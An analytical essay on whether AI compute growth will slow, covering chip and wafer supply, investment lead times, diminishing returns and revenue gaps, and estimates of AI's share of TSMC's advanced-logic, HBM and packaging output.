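Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take over AI compute slightly faster than in You's illustration. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dylan Patel*, he said that they were getting about 30% of the AI compute added that year and would get 40–50% in 2027. He expected them to control "most of the usable flops in the world" by the end of 2028. He projected that the world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029.

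He has been raising his forecasts. In March he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic could get well above 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, but would find it very hard. By August he expected both companies to pass 5 gigawatts.

The projection for 2028 depends on another large jump in the two companies' share of new AI compute, to well over half of what the world adds that year. Their share of all AI compute can't exceed the largest share they have taken of any year's additions, so taking half each year would never give them most of the total. Patel discussed a case in which they take 70–80% of the 2028 additions. By a rough calculation from his figures, they would then have about 45% of the world's AI power capacity and around half of its computing performance, because their chips would be newer than average. He said new chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt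 as the previous generation.

He also had doubts about that case. Renting compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and even a small company can make money at that price by running an open-weight model. To get 70% of new supply, OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25–50 million for the same amount. Even then, Amazon, Google and Meta might refuse to sell them that much. Rules or safety concerns that delay new models would also reduce the revenue the two companies need to outbid other buyers.

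Developers can also expand training somewhat by using more of the chips they already have. According to Patel, Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months for the initial training of its Mythos model, although it had gigawatts of capacity. He estimated that about half of a leading lab's compute goes to research, 40% to inference and only 10% to developing the final model. A lab could therefore do a much larger training run without more chips, but it would have to give up experiments or revenue, and co-ordinating chips at many sites is difficult. As with the other kinds of spare supply, this growth stops once training uses all the capacity the lab has.

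### Why larger projects may take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for smaller steps and see the results before continuing. They can't judge a step until the hardware is running and customers are using the new model. Larger steps take longer to plan and build, so investors wait longer between decisions.

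Epoch AI estimated this delay, or lead time, for different sizes of investment:

| Main task | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
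| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to around 2035. The delay is five years because delays accumulate as the cluster grows. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would give a delay of only about two years, since growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases.

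The evidence that lead times grow by one year per tenfold increase is thin. That figure is an average over six kinds of project, most of which have wide ranges and few real examples. Estimated lead times grow by a year or less between $3 billion and $30 billion, but by two or three years between $30 billion and $300 billion, when upgrading existing factories is no longer enough. Most of the delay on the way to a trillion dollars therefore comes from having to build new chip factories, which is also the problem when AI runs out of other buyers' wafers.

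Epoch AI was unsure how much each tenfold increase adds to the wait. Its headline estimate was a year, but near the end of the essay it considered that the increase might add "4 months instead of 8 months". Companies can also shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have funding, or by opening a large site one building at a time. xAI built the first Colossus in about a sixth of the typical time for a project of its size.

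OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed so far. Its cloud compute bill grew 2.4 times, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Patel also said that customers contract for most compute well before anyone builds it, so buyers don't always wait for results. This weakens the claim that investors pause after every step. Lead times could still slow growth, though, because OpenAI hasn't yet reached the scale at which Epoch AI expected the longest delays.

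### Can factories or software prevent the slowdown?

The main reply is that chip supply can expand. Shulman argued in 2023 that if a shortage of factories were holding back very profitable AI systems, buyers could afford to pay ten times the usual cost to get new factories sooner. But the expansion would have to be very fast. In the example at the start, wafer output would need to multiply by 2.3 each year for AI compute to keep multiplying by 3.2 without AI taking a rising share of wafers. Even the recent 2.5-fold annual growth would require 85% more wafers every year. If wafer output grew 30% a year instead of 17%, a tenfold increase in AI compute would take about four years instead of five.

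Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, argued that the profits would make a much faster expansion hard to resist. He estimated that $6 billion of factory investment builds enough capacity to make a gigawatt of AI chips every year. If each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year, five years of production would generate over $1 trillion. That revenue figure is high compared with Dylan Patel's estimate of roughly $50–60 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic, and the total doesn't subtract the cost of data centres, power and research. But even a small fraction of it would repay the factory investment many times over.

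Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers would expand, but said the signal takes a long time to travel down the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, wasn't planning to supply enough for 100 machines a year. By August it was aiming to do so by the end of the decade. Patel thought a direct payment of $10 billion could speed this up, but every other supplier would need similar help. He didn't expect AI companies to provide it in the next few years because they were short of capital. TSMC was also slow to respond. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, points out that TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had already set off the boom in data-centre spending.

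Better software could make up for some of the lost growth. Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result with less compute, and as Shulman noted, it can improve every chip already in use, while a better chip design only helps chips made afterwards. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate.

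## The view that rising cost and shrinking returns end the growth first

Even with plenty of chips and electricity, AI companies could stop expanding because the next expansion isn't worth its price. The argument has three premises:

1. The cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used.
2. Measured capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase brings a similar gain.
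3. Investors pay for an increase only if they expect it to earn more than it costs.

If all three hold, each step costs about ten times as much as the one before for a similar gain. Spending must eventually stop unless each gain is also worth about ten times as much money as the last.

The premises don't say when that point comes. In this invented example, the first step costs $1 billion and is worth $50 billion:

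| Tenfold increase | Cost | Value, if every gain is worth the same | Value, if it triples each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Second | $10 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Third | $100 billion | $50 billion | $450 billion |
| Fourth | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $1.35 trillion |
| Fifth | $10 trillion | $50 billion | $4.05 trillion |

The third step loses money if the value stays constant, and the fifth does if the value keeps tripling. Each step is a tenfold increase, which takes about 20 months at fourfold growth a year, so the two cases differ by more than three years of growth.

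Compute also gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year at the rate Nesov used. Each tenfold increase in compute would then cost about six times as much as the previous one, so the value of each gain would have to rise only sixfold to match the cost.

### Ord's case that returns are shrinking

The clearest statement of the second premise is the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). He starts with a chart that OpenAI published to promote o1, its first reasoning model. Accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest rises in a nearly straight line as compute grows, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by about the same factor. The pattern is the same whether OpenAI used the extra compute to train the model or to let it work longer on each answer.

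GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Ord points out that people in most fields would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would see a constant need for such increases as a sign that the method was failing.

Ord makes the same point about the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. Test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, halved from 6 to 3 while compute grew a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that a second halving would need another millionfold increase and that a third was "probably" out of reach. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes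 ten years.

This is strictly a power law, but over a few tenfold increases in computing it looks like a logarithm. Under OpenAI's formula, the first tenfold increase removes about 11% of the original loss, and the third removes about 9%.

Ord thinks better algorithms don't remove the problem. By the estimate he uses, they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three a year, but each further gain still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

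The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes how shrinking returns could end the growth. It estimates that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million and expects the next generation of runs to cost $1–10 billion. AI companies are making these investments without knowing what they will earn, because many businesses are struggling to adopt AI. If the revenue doesn't come, AI companies may cut their spending sharply, and progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

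### How much revenue the spending needs

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known estimate of the revenue needed to pay for AI chips and data centres. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he started with Nvidia's AI chip sales, which were then heading for $50 billion a year. He doubled this to cover the other costs of a data centre, then doubled it again because the businesses using the chips need to keep about half their revenue as margin. One year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime.

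He has repeated the sum each year since. The Nvidia figures for 2024 to 2026 below follow from dividing his totals by four.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly chip sales | Data-centre cost | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
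| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

In the 2024 version, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion a year each in AI revenue, and six other companies with $5 billion each. He considered these figures generous, but they still left a $500 billion shortfall.

That subtraction compares one year's revenue with an amount the chips have several years to earn. The comparison would be fair if spending were steady, because each year's revenue would also have to cover part of the cost of earlier chips. But spending has been rising fast and those earlier purchases were much smaller, so the subtraction overstates the shortfall. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) puts the lifetime revenue needed for everything built since ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion, or $600 billion a year over five years. Anthropic was then rumoured to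 be earning at a rate of $60 billion a year.

The true gap may be smaller because Meta earns money by using chips to choose advertisements, and nobody reports that money as AI revenue. But it may also be larger, because the calculation leaves out interest, and Cahn expects the calculation to miss a growing share of the cost as memory prices rise and companies buy more chips from Nvidia's competitors.

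Cahn's firm, Sequoia, has an interest in the answer because it invests in start-ups, many of which rent compute. He says openly that a glut would help them by making compute cheaper. He thought in 2023 that companies were already building too much GPU capacity, but rental prices were still rising in the spring of 2026.

*How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, estimated that meeting demand in 2030 would take $500 billion of investment a year. Cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue to fund this. Bain estimated that yearly revenue would fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud, and also spent on computing everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

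A year later, Bain had tripled its estimate. It now expects yearly spending to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, which at the same ratio requires $6 trillion in revenue, as Dina (2026) reports in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. Existing kinds of AI product might supply $1.2–1.8 trillion of that. Bain sees up to about another $200 billion in chatbots that carry advertising, $400 billion in self-driving vehicles and other automation, and $900 billion in robots and industrial simulation. Even with all of these, about $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet. Bain sells advice to companies facing such decisions, so it has a reason to make the problem look large.

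The $6 trillion revenue figure depends heavily on the assumed ratio of revenue to investment. Bain multiplies yearly investment by four, while Cahn multiplies it by two. By Cahn's method, sustaining investment of $1.5 trillion a year would require $3 trillion in revenue, and existing products might cover about half of that.

AI could break even on less revenue than Bain's $6 trillion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, counts AI as breaking even when revenue covers the equipment's yearly loss in value, its running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. If companies spent $1.5 trillion every year on equipment that lasted five years, and investors wanted a 10% return, the loss in value and the cost of capital would come to about $1.9 trillion a year. Running costs would have to exceed $4 trillion a year to bring the total to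 Bain's figure. Bain's $6 trillion is better read as the revenue AI would need to match the finances of today's cloud companies.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Cloud companies invest partly to keep their existing customers, so they may keep spending even if the new capacity earns little.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), by an academic at Columbia Business School, is probably the most careful sceptical work of 2026, though it doesn't predict a collapse. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that planned US projects would take 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or telecoms booms took. More of the money now comes from outside lenders and investors, through arrangements that can hide who owes what if a project fails. These lenders and investors are betting that a few tenants will keep paying and that the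 chips will hold their value.

Aschenbrenner cited Victorian railways as proof that investors will fund something this big. Cahn draws the opposite lesson from them, because many railway investors lost their money. He thinks owners of AI chips are in a weaker position than railway owners were, because a rival can easily offer the same computing and each new generation of chips makes the old one less valuable. Mark Zandi of Moody's makes a similar comparison with the internet. He says investors were right about its potential, but many "still lost lots of money" (Pringle, 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*).

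So far, companies have kept buying chips despite the revenue gap, even as the amount Cahn calculated grew more than sevenfold in under three years. He could still be right, because most of the chips have years left to earn back their cost. Fernholz reports in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?* that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all forecast a jump in free cash flow in 2028. If the jump doesn't come that year, investors will have much stronger reasons to pull back.

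### The 2022 forecast that costs would soon stop the growth

The date forecast in an earlier version of the cost argument has already passed. In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They extended that trend and calculated its cost at Google's cloud rates.

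On a deliberately low estimate, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train in 2020. If the trend continued, training the largest model would cost $450 million by the end of 2021, $13 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. They expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly.

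The prediction that the trend couldn't last was correct. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, and at that rate the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used roughly a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that training compute had actually doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, which is fourfold growth a year.

But growth at that slower rate stayed affordable for much longer than Lohn and Musser expected. They thought progress would come to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to prioritise talent over computing power. Instead, training compute kept growing, and Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

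Part of the mistake was comparing the costs with those of the Higgs search and the Apollo programme. These were public projects that earned no revenue, so their budgets are a poor guide to what a company will pay for a product it can sell. ChatGPT came out ten months after the paper and showed that there were customers. Today's growth must also slow eventually, but we can't tell when, or how fast compute will grow afterwards, by extending a cost curve until it passes GDP.

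### Whether value can keep up with cost

Ord gives the main reply to his own argument, which is that the financial return on a better model may rise much faster than its test scores or predictions improve. If it rises fast enough, each model's profits can pay for the next one until chips or power run out. But some of that return only moves between companies. A developer with a slightly better model may win its rivals' customers, which justifies its own spending but doesn't help the industry as a whole cover its costs.

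A small gain can also make a whole job automatable. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of jobs correctly, so somebody has to check them all. At 99.9%, it will complete 90%. That gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the model worth far more to an employer, but its cost is less certain. It requires a tenfold cut in mistakes, which would be unaffordable if mistakes at work fell as slowly as the prediction errors in Ord's example, though there's no logical reason why they must. Investors may also give up if the next two or three increases in computing all fall short of such a threshold.

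Falling prices can widen the market, as Cahn argued in 2023, because uses that were too expensive become worthwhile. Revenue rises only if the added use more than makes up for the lower price, so if the price halves, customers must buy more than twice as much. Even then, companies that bought chips at the old price may not recover the cost.

The second premise also applies to only part of what companies spend. They can earn more from the compute that serves customers by serving more of them, even if the model doesn't improve. Dylan Patel estimates that about 40% of a leading lab's compute serves customers.

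All these replies have a limit, because value can't rise tenfold many times in an economy of roughly today's size. An industry that earns $100 billion a year could grow tenfold fewer than three times before its revenue matched the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn. To grow further, AI would have to make the economy much larger as well as take over existing work. Ord mentions one route, in which models become good enough to find better algorithms themselves. Developers would then need to pay for larger training runs only until models reached that point.

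## How much of the world's chip output goes to AI

AI accounts for about a third of the world's chip revenue but only a few percent of its silicon. It uses around 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Advanced logic matters most to the argument about a slowdown, and the best published estimate of AI's share of it is 10–12% in 2025. The true figure may have been closer to 20%, and it has risen quickly since.

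Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts chip sales in dollars. TrendForce, another research firm, tracks memory production, and TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast Summary Q3 2025 Update* (2025) covers wafers of every kind. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate how many wafers AI chips use. TSMC rarely separates AI from its other business, but its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a share for AI accelerators alone.

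| Share of what | Period | AI's share | Source | Range and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue | 2026 (forecast) | 36.5% | Gartner | Chips for AI data centres; an April forecast for "AI semiconductors" was about 30% |
| All wafers, by area | 2025 | Roughly 3–4% | Calculated from TechInsights, TrendForce and Epoch AI | Leaves out ordinary memory in AI servers |
| Advanced logic wafers | 2025 | 10–12% | Epoch AI | Accelerators from four designers; TSMC's revenue suggests the total could be about 20% |
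| TSMC's N3 wafers | 2026 (forecast) | Just under 60% | SemiAnalysis | Accelerators, host processors and networking; 86% in 2027 |
| HBM, by value | 2025 | About 90% | Epoch AI | Four designers; 85% in the first quarter, 97% in the last |
| CoWoS packaging wafers | 2025 | About 87% | Epoch AI | Four designers; 83–99% depending on the quarter |
| DRAM wafers | End of 2026 (forecast) | 22% | TrendForce | HBM only; 18% at the end of 2025, 30% at the end of 2027 |
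| TSMC's revenue | 2025 | "High-teens" percent | TSMC | Accelerators only |

### Revenue and silicon area

In August 2026, Gartner forecast that chip sales would reach $1.56 trillion in 2026, 92% more than in 2025. It expected AI data centres to account for 36.5% of that, or about $570 billion, and for more than 53% of chip sales by 2030.

Memory prices make these percentages hard to interpret. Gartner expected memory revenue to almost quadruple in 2026, from $220 billion to $837 billion, and revenue from all other chips to grow by 22%. Much of the increase in memory revenue comes from higher prices. In April, Gartner estimated that average prices would rise 125% for DRAM (the working memory in computers, of which HBM is one type) and 234% for flash storage. Phone and PC makers pay these higher prices too, so a rise in memory prices can raise or lower AI's share of revenue.

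In January 2026, Gartner estimated that AI processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and networking chips made up nearly a third of 2025 chip sales, or about $260 billion. In April, it forecast that AI would make up about 30% of a much larger market in 2026, or roughly $400 billion, so AI revenue would grow by about half while AI's share fell slightly. Between April and August, Gartner raised its forecast for the whole market by $235 billion, of which memory made up $204 billion, and raised AI's share to 36.5%. Some of the increase in AI's share may come from a wider definition, because the August figure covers an "AI data center ecosystem" and the April figure covered "AI semiconductors".

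AI uses an estimated 3–4% of the world's silicon area, about a tenth of its share of revenue. TechInsights estimated in September 2025 that DRAM took 16% of all wafers, and TrendForce estimates that HBM took 18% of the three largest suppliers' DRAM wafers by the end of that year. Multiplying the two puts HBM at 2.9% of all wafers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips also used about 400,000 logic wafers and 560,000 packaging wafers, which add less than one percentage point because the world's factories process more than 100 million wafers a year.

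High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes much more silicon per bit than other DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM to use 22% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but supply 9% of the bits. Its 2025 figures, 18% and 8%, imply that a bit of HBM needed about 2.5 times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM. SemiAnalysis puts the ratio at roughly three and expects it to approach four with HBM4, the newest generation. TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, gives a ratio of four and reports that AI will use nearly 20% of DRAM capacity in 2026, counting both HBM and GDDR7, a fast graphics memory.

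These DRAM estimates leave out the ordinary memory in AI servers, which is growing quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, each Vera processor in Nvidia's next racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes of this memory, three times as much as the previous generation. AI's share of all DRAM is therefore higher than HBM's 22%.

### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

No company publishes the number of wafers that go into AI chips, so Epoch AI works it out from company accounts. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, it estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced, how much logic, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those chips needed, and what fraction of the world's supply that was.

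Epoch AI first counts the chips. Nvidia and AMD report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI guesses how sales were split between models, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. Google doesn't sell its TPUs as a separate product line, so Epoch AI starts with revenue at Broadcom, which helps produce them. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for one quarter of its 2026 financial year. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking chips and assigned 85% of the rest to TPUs, which left about $5.5 billion. From this, it estimated that Google received 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. The 2025 shares depend partly on this estimate, because many chips sold in early 2026 used wafers from late 2025.

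Epoch AI estimates that output of Amazon's Trainium2 chip grew from 210,000 to 335,000 a quarter during 2025. It simply extended that growth to estimate 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, give or take 30%.

The count also includes unsold chips. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of it related to data-centre GPUs, and converts the dollars into chips using production costs (about $3,480 for an H200), which are far below selling prices. It also assumes that about 70% of half-finished chips had already reached packaging, and so had used memory and packaging capacity as well as logic.

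Export controls left some finished chips without buyers. In April 2025 the US restricted sales of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost, that inventory amounts to 600,000–700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same number, which supports the cost estimates.

The next step converts chips into wafers:

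**logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)**

Suppose a wafer has room for 60 single-die chips, 70% of the dies work, and 97% of those survive packaging. Each wafer then yields about 41 finished chips, so making a million chips takes about 24,500 wafers. If each chip used two dies of that size, it would take twice as many wafers. Epoch AI puts the share of working dies at 50–85% for advanced nodes, with larger dies failing more often.

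For packaging, Epoch AI estimates the size of each chip's interposer from its logic dies and memory stacks, then calculates how many interposers fit on a packaging wafer. For HBM, it multiplies each chip's memory by an estimated price per gigabyte. Both totals include an allowance for failed packages.

The global wafer supply can be estimated from TSMC's revenue from each node. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers. At $20,000 per 3 nm wafer and $17,500 per 5 nm wafer, that is about 400,000 and 576,000 wafers. TSMC has an estimated 90% of world capacity, so the global supply was about 1.08 million wafers for the quarter.

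Industry analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth between those dates. It estimates the world HBM market by dividing one supplier's revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. By this method, the market grew from $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.2 billion in the fourth, and the total for the year matches Micron's figure of $35 billion.

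Epoch AI then adjusts for the time between production and sale, allowing ten weeks from finishing a logic wafer to selling the chip and eight weeks from packaging to sale. It therefore counts 77% of the logic in each quarter's sales, and two-thirds of the packaging and HBM, as produced in the previous quarter.

Finally, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation to measure the uncertainty. It gives each uncertain input a low, middle and high value, draws a random value for every input, and calculates the shares. After 10,000 repetitions, it reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI says it draws each input independently. Errors in different inputs therefore tend to cancel out, and the ranges will be too narrow if the real errors are mostly in the same direction.

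### Epoch AI's results for 2025

In Epoch AI's first analysis, the four designers used 12% of the 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers, or roughly 400,000. Epoch AI's later methodology gives a share of about 10% for 2025, up from 7% in 2024, and its announcement of the data set gives 11%.

These percentages are consistent with almost the same number of AI wafers. The first analysis assumed that TSMC made logic dies 16 weeks before the chips were sold, so it compared 2025's chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. Supply was growing quickly, so the total for the calendar year was larger, at 3.8 million wafers according to the methodology's figures. 400,000 AI wafers are 12% of the total for the earlier period and a little over 10% of the total for the calendar year.

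Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined.

Epoch AI's figures for the four designers' share of packaging in 2025 differ in a similar way: over 90% in its first analysis, "roughly 80–85%" in the announcement and 87% in the methodology. The methodology attributes 377,000 packaging wafers to Nvidia, or 58.5% of the total. This implies a world supply of about 644,000 wafers, of which the four designers used about 560,000. The first analysis used a supply of 580,000–625,000 because it counted a slightly earlier period, when TSMC had less capacity. The same 560,000 wafers would be 90–97% of that supply.

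The 80–85% figure covers only the months after TSMC's expansion had eased the shortage, not the whole year. The four designers used 99% of supply in the first quarter of 2025, then 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three quarters.

The four designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM in 2024 and 90% in 2025, reaching 97% in the last quarter. Nvidia's share rose from 46% to 69%, mainly because its newer chips carry much more memory.

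US export controls also removed Chinese buyers from the HBM market. In the last quarter of 2024, before the controls took effect, 36% of the world's HBM went to buyers other than the four designers. Epoch AI attributes much of this to Chinese stockpiling, citing a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December. In the next quarter, the other buyers' share fell to 15%.

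Outside estimates agree well with Epoch AI's packaging and memory results. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000. TrendForce's HBM shares for the four designers add up to 95% in 2025, a little above Epoch AI's 90%. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's N3 output are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, but that comparison tests only the supply of logic wafers. No comparison in Epoch AI's methodology tests how many of those wafers went into AI chips.

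### What TSMC's own revenue implies

A rough check against TSMC's accounts suggests that 10–12% is too low for AI accelerators as a whole. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and a "high-teens" percentage of that, or about $21–23 billion, came from AI accelerators. In Epoch AI's model, the four designers spent only $15.3 billion on the work TSMC does: $7.0 billion on logic wafers and $8.3 billion on packaging.

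If all of the missing $5–8 billion was for advanced logic wafers, AI accelerators took 20–23% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm revenue. That is probably too high, because some of the gap may come from packaging prices, testing or chips made on older nodes. Some of it must also come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, which would raise AI's total share even if Epoch AI was right about the four it does track.

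Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reported a projection that AI processors would use 688,000 wafers in 2025, worth $14.6 billion. That would be 18% of Epoch AI's figure for world supply in the calendar year. This forecast deserves less weight than TSMC's accounts, but both suggest that Epoch AI's figure for AI's share is more likely to be too low than too high.

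TSMC's better-known category, high-performance computing, is a poor measure of its AI sales because it includes processors for PCs and game consoles as well as AI chips, as Tom's Hardware points out. In 2025 the category made up 58% of TSMC's revenue, about three times as much as AI accelerators did. In the third quarter of 2026 it made up 68%, and smartphones 21%, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call.

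In January 2026, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. When an analyst asked for an update in July, chief executive C.C. Wei declined to give a number but said growth was "stronger than what we said before" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

These statements allow a rough estimate for 2026. If accelerator revenue grew at the January rate, it would reach about $34 billion, or 20% of the revenue TSMC now expects for the year. Growth has been faster than that, so 20% is a reasonable lower limit.

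If accelerators accounted for all the growth in TSMC's high-performance computing revenue since 2025, they would have brought in about $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or just over 40% of the company's revenue. That is an upper limit, and the real share is probably lower, because TSMC also reports rising demand for networking chips and for the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that AI agents use.

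### Why SemiAnalysis finds a much larger share

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These estimates can be consistent with Epoch AI's 10–12%, because the two sources cover different nodes, years and kinds of chip.

Estimates of AI's share of chip output depend most on which process node they count. Epoch AI counts the N5 and N3 families together. In 2025, most AI chips used the N5 family, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2, while N3 mainly supplied phones and PCs. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3. A company that moves its AI chips from N5 to N3 raises AI's share of N3 even if it uses no more wafers in total.

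SemiAnalysis also counts the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers, which Epoch AI leaves out.

Combining the N3 estimate with TSMC's revenue gives an idea of AI's share of all advanced logic in 2026. In the third quarter, TSMC earned 69% of its wafer revenue from advanced logic: 8% from its new 2 nm node, 33% from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm. If AI took 60% of the 3 nm revenue, that alone would be about 20 of the 69 percentage points, or 29% of advanced logic revenue.

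AI's use of N5 adds to that. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026, and Blackwell uses the N5 family. If AI accounted for a quarter of 5 nm revenue, for example, its share of advanced logic would be about 39%. A share of 30–40% is therefore plausible for 2026, counting CPUs and networking. From there, AI's share could grow about threefold at most, compared with eightfold or more from Epoch AI's 2025 figure.

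The 86% forecast for 2027 overstates how close AI is to using all advanced logic. Phone makers are moving their newest processors to 2 nm, partly because N3 is hard to get, and TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. Phone makers will replace much of the N3 supply they give up with 2 nm wafers.

Phone makers may also have to give up wafers they had planned to use. SemiAnalysis expected them to need 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, but higher memory prices were likely to reduce phone sales. It calculated that moving a quarter of those wafers to AI would be enough to make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUs, if Nvidia or Google could also get the memory and packaging.

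### Which errors matter most

The largest uncertainty is what counts as AI. Accelerators made up under 20% of TSMC's 2025 revenue and all high-performance computing made up 58%, and the share from AI data centres lies somewhere in between. CPUs are particularly hard to classify, since the same chip can run AI agents in one server and an ordinary database in another. Analysts must also decide whether to count ordinary memory in AI servers. All these estimates exclude phone processors, although many phones now run small AI models.

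The estimate also depends on manufacturing yields. If half of the dies on a wafer work, a designer needs 1.7 times as many wafers as it would if 85% worked. If Epoch AI's 12% was based on an average yield of 70% and the real average was 50%, the share would be about 17%, which would close much of the gap with AI's share of TSMC's revenue. Chip designers and TSMC keep yields secret, so outsiders can't easily check them.

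Undisclosed sales add less uncertainty to the total than to the estimates for individual companies. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs in early 2026 extends about 40% either side of the middle estimate, but Google, AMD and Amazon together account for less than 3 percentage points of AI's 10% share of logic output. Nvidia accounts for 7.4 points, so if it made 20% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the total would rise by about 1.5 points.

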